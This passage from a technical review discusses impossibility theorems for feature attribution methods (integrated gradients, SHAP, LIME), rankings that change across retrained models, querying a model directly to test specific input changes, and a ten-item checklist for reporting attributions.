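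Part of the gap on the tables probably comes from how the recourse test uses the scores. Gradients, SmoothGrad and the researchers' version of LIME return slopes, while integrated gradients and SHAP return contributions, whose sign also depends on whether the feature x is above or below its baseline x′. For f = 2x with a baseline of 0, the score at x = −1 is −2 although the slope is 2, so the test can fail even on a linear model. Dividing by x − x′ would correct this. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which made x − x′ almost never negative, than when it was the mean.

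This doesn't exempt the methods from the theorem, which covers every way of reading the scores. It also doesn't explain the results on images, where slopes failed too. Those results may partly reflect very small effects. Bilodeau and colleagues found that with ranges narrower than those they tested, the output sometimes didn't change at all at the computer's numerical precision.

### Responses to the theorem

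*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes models that attribute their outputs to groups of features, contrasts its own impossibility results with that of Bilodeau and colleagues. It argues that it is unsurprising that a linear summary fails on a highly nonlinear model, and that attribution already fails for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. But g has a single kink, so the failure Bilodeau and colleagues describe doesn't require a complicated function either. *Sum-of-Parts* also objects that they offer no clear way forward, although their paper includes a procedure that works by querying the model.

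Some later papers misdescribe the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it proves completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But in the proof, every complete and linear method gives the same score to the feature in question. The inference would fail even if all the methods agreed, so comparing two such methods would not reveal the error.

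### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker and colleagues prove a separate result about rankings of features across several trained models. In their setting, each model gives every feature an overall importance, such as its average absolute SHAP score over a data set. They consider three requirements for a ranking:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher importance than another, the ranking puts it first.
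- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a change in output.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are near-copies, and training produces f = x₁ with one random seed and f = x₂ with another. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second. A stable ranking must order them the same way for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave them tied, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof assumes only that such a pair of models exists, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property.

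Correlation alone doesn't produce the Rashomon property. If the target is exactly 3x₁ + x₂ and the features have the same spread, linear regression recovers the coefficients from any adequate sample and always ranks x₁ first, even if the correlation is 0.9. The argument that both orders must occur relies on the features having interchangeable roles in the data, and on a training procedure that uses randomness and has no built-in preference between them. The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who explains one deployed model without claiming that the ranking would survive retraining. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a proof assistant, but this can't show whether the assumptions hold for a particular data set.

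The theorem requires only that both orders are possible, even if one is rare. In a survey of 77 public data sets, Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose training several models, averaging the importances, and reporting a tie when the average difference between two features is less than 1.96 standard errors. If Δ is the true average difference and σ is its standard deviation across models, they recommend at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models. For σ = 1, this means 11 models when Δ = 0.5 and 271 when Δ = 0.1. When Δ = 0, no number of models can settle the order, so a tie is the right answer.

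The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. If a bank has deployed the model f = x₁, the average still gives x₂ half the importance, even though changing x₂ doesn't change the model's output for any applicant. The average is therefore more useful to a researcher studying the data than to an applicant asking about a decision.

### Querying the model directly

If users know which change they want to test, the simplest approach is to make it and run the model again. For example, two evaluations, one before the change and one after, are enough to tell whether raising one feature by a given amount raises the output.

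Bilodeau and colleagues used this approach to obtain the correct answers in their experiments. With 20 values per feature, a record with ten features takes 200 evaluations. Their SHAP estimates for tabular data, averaged over 100 reference inputs and 500 coalitions, took about 50,000 evaluations per record and were usually less informative about these questions.

The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when several features may matter only in combination. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and ask whether changing each pixel by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. They assume that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any pixel. If the change in output reaches 1% at some point, it must therefore be above zero everywhere within 0.01 of that point. If this region lies entirely within the allowed range, it covers 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 of the range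 for each pixel, or 0.4¹⁰ of all combinations. Random sampling finds it with 90% probability after about 22,000 evaluations, close to the 20,000 they report.

The calculation does not cover effects that peak at the edge of the range, for example when all ten pixels change by the full 5%. Such an effect occupies only 0.2¹⁰ of the combinations, and the same sampling would take about 22 million evaluations to detect it. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per pixel leaves no point more than 0.0084 from a grid point, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations are certain to detect the effect. For a single pixel, three evaluations are enough.

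These guarantees depend on a known limit on how quickly the output can change with the input, which users of large networks rarely have. Without one, a search can find an effect but can't prove that none exists. Users can still test the specific changes that matter to them, such as removing the whole watermark, and use attributions to suggest others to test.

Running the model on a changed input also shows only how the model behaves. Sarpong and Commey list claims from applied papers that no standard attribution supports by itself. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution score, and another is that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. Running the model again settles the first claim, but the second requires a causal model of the world. For example, someone who pays off a debt may also change their income,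 savings and credit score, and a query that alters only the debt misses those changes.

### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that a study should report along with its attributions. They fill in the list for integrated gradients on an image classifier, with illustrative values:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; logit of the predicted class |
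| 2. Features, grouping and display | Individual pixels |
| 3. Baseline | The same image after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 30 pixels |
| 4. Meaning of an absent feature | Its value in that single baseline |
| 5. Path or choice of coalitions | Straight line, 200 steps |
| 6. Axioms satisfied or not | Completeness, sensitivity, dummy, linearity, symmetry, implementation invariance |
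| 7. Approximation error and randomness | Error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| 8. Sanity checks | Passes when the weights are randomised layer by layer |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Insertion area 0.74; largest change in the map 0.18 for input changes of up to 0.02 |
| 10. Known failure modes | Saturation; unfamiliar images along the path |

The list helps when two maps disagree. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and finally measuring each map's numerical error. Only a difference that remains after these steps is a substantive disagreement between the methods.

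Their example has some gaps. Item 2 should also state whether the map keeps the signs of the scores and how it combines the three colour values of a pixel. The insertion area in item 9 is hard to judge without the result for a random order. Item 10 does not mention that a blurred baseline tends to favour edges.

The ten items do not include the conclusion the user wants to draw from the map. A study could add an eleventh item that states this claim and gives the result of a direct test. If the claim is that the classifier relies on a dog's head, the study would report the logit before and after replacing the head, and what replaced it.
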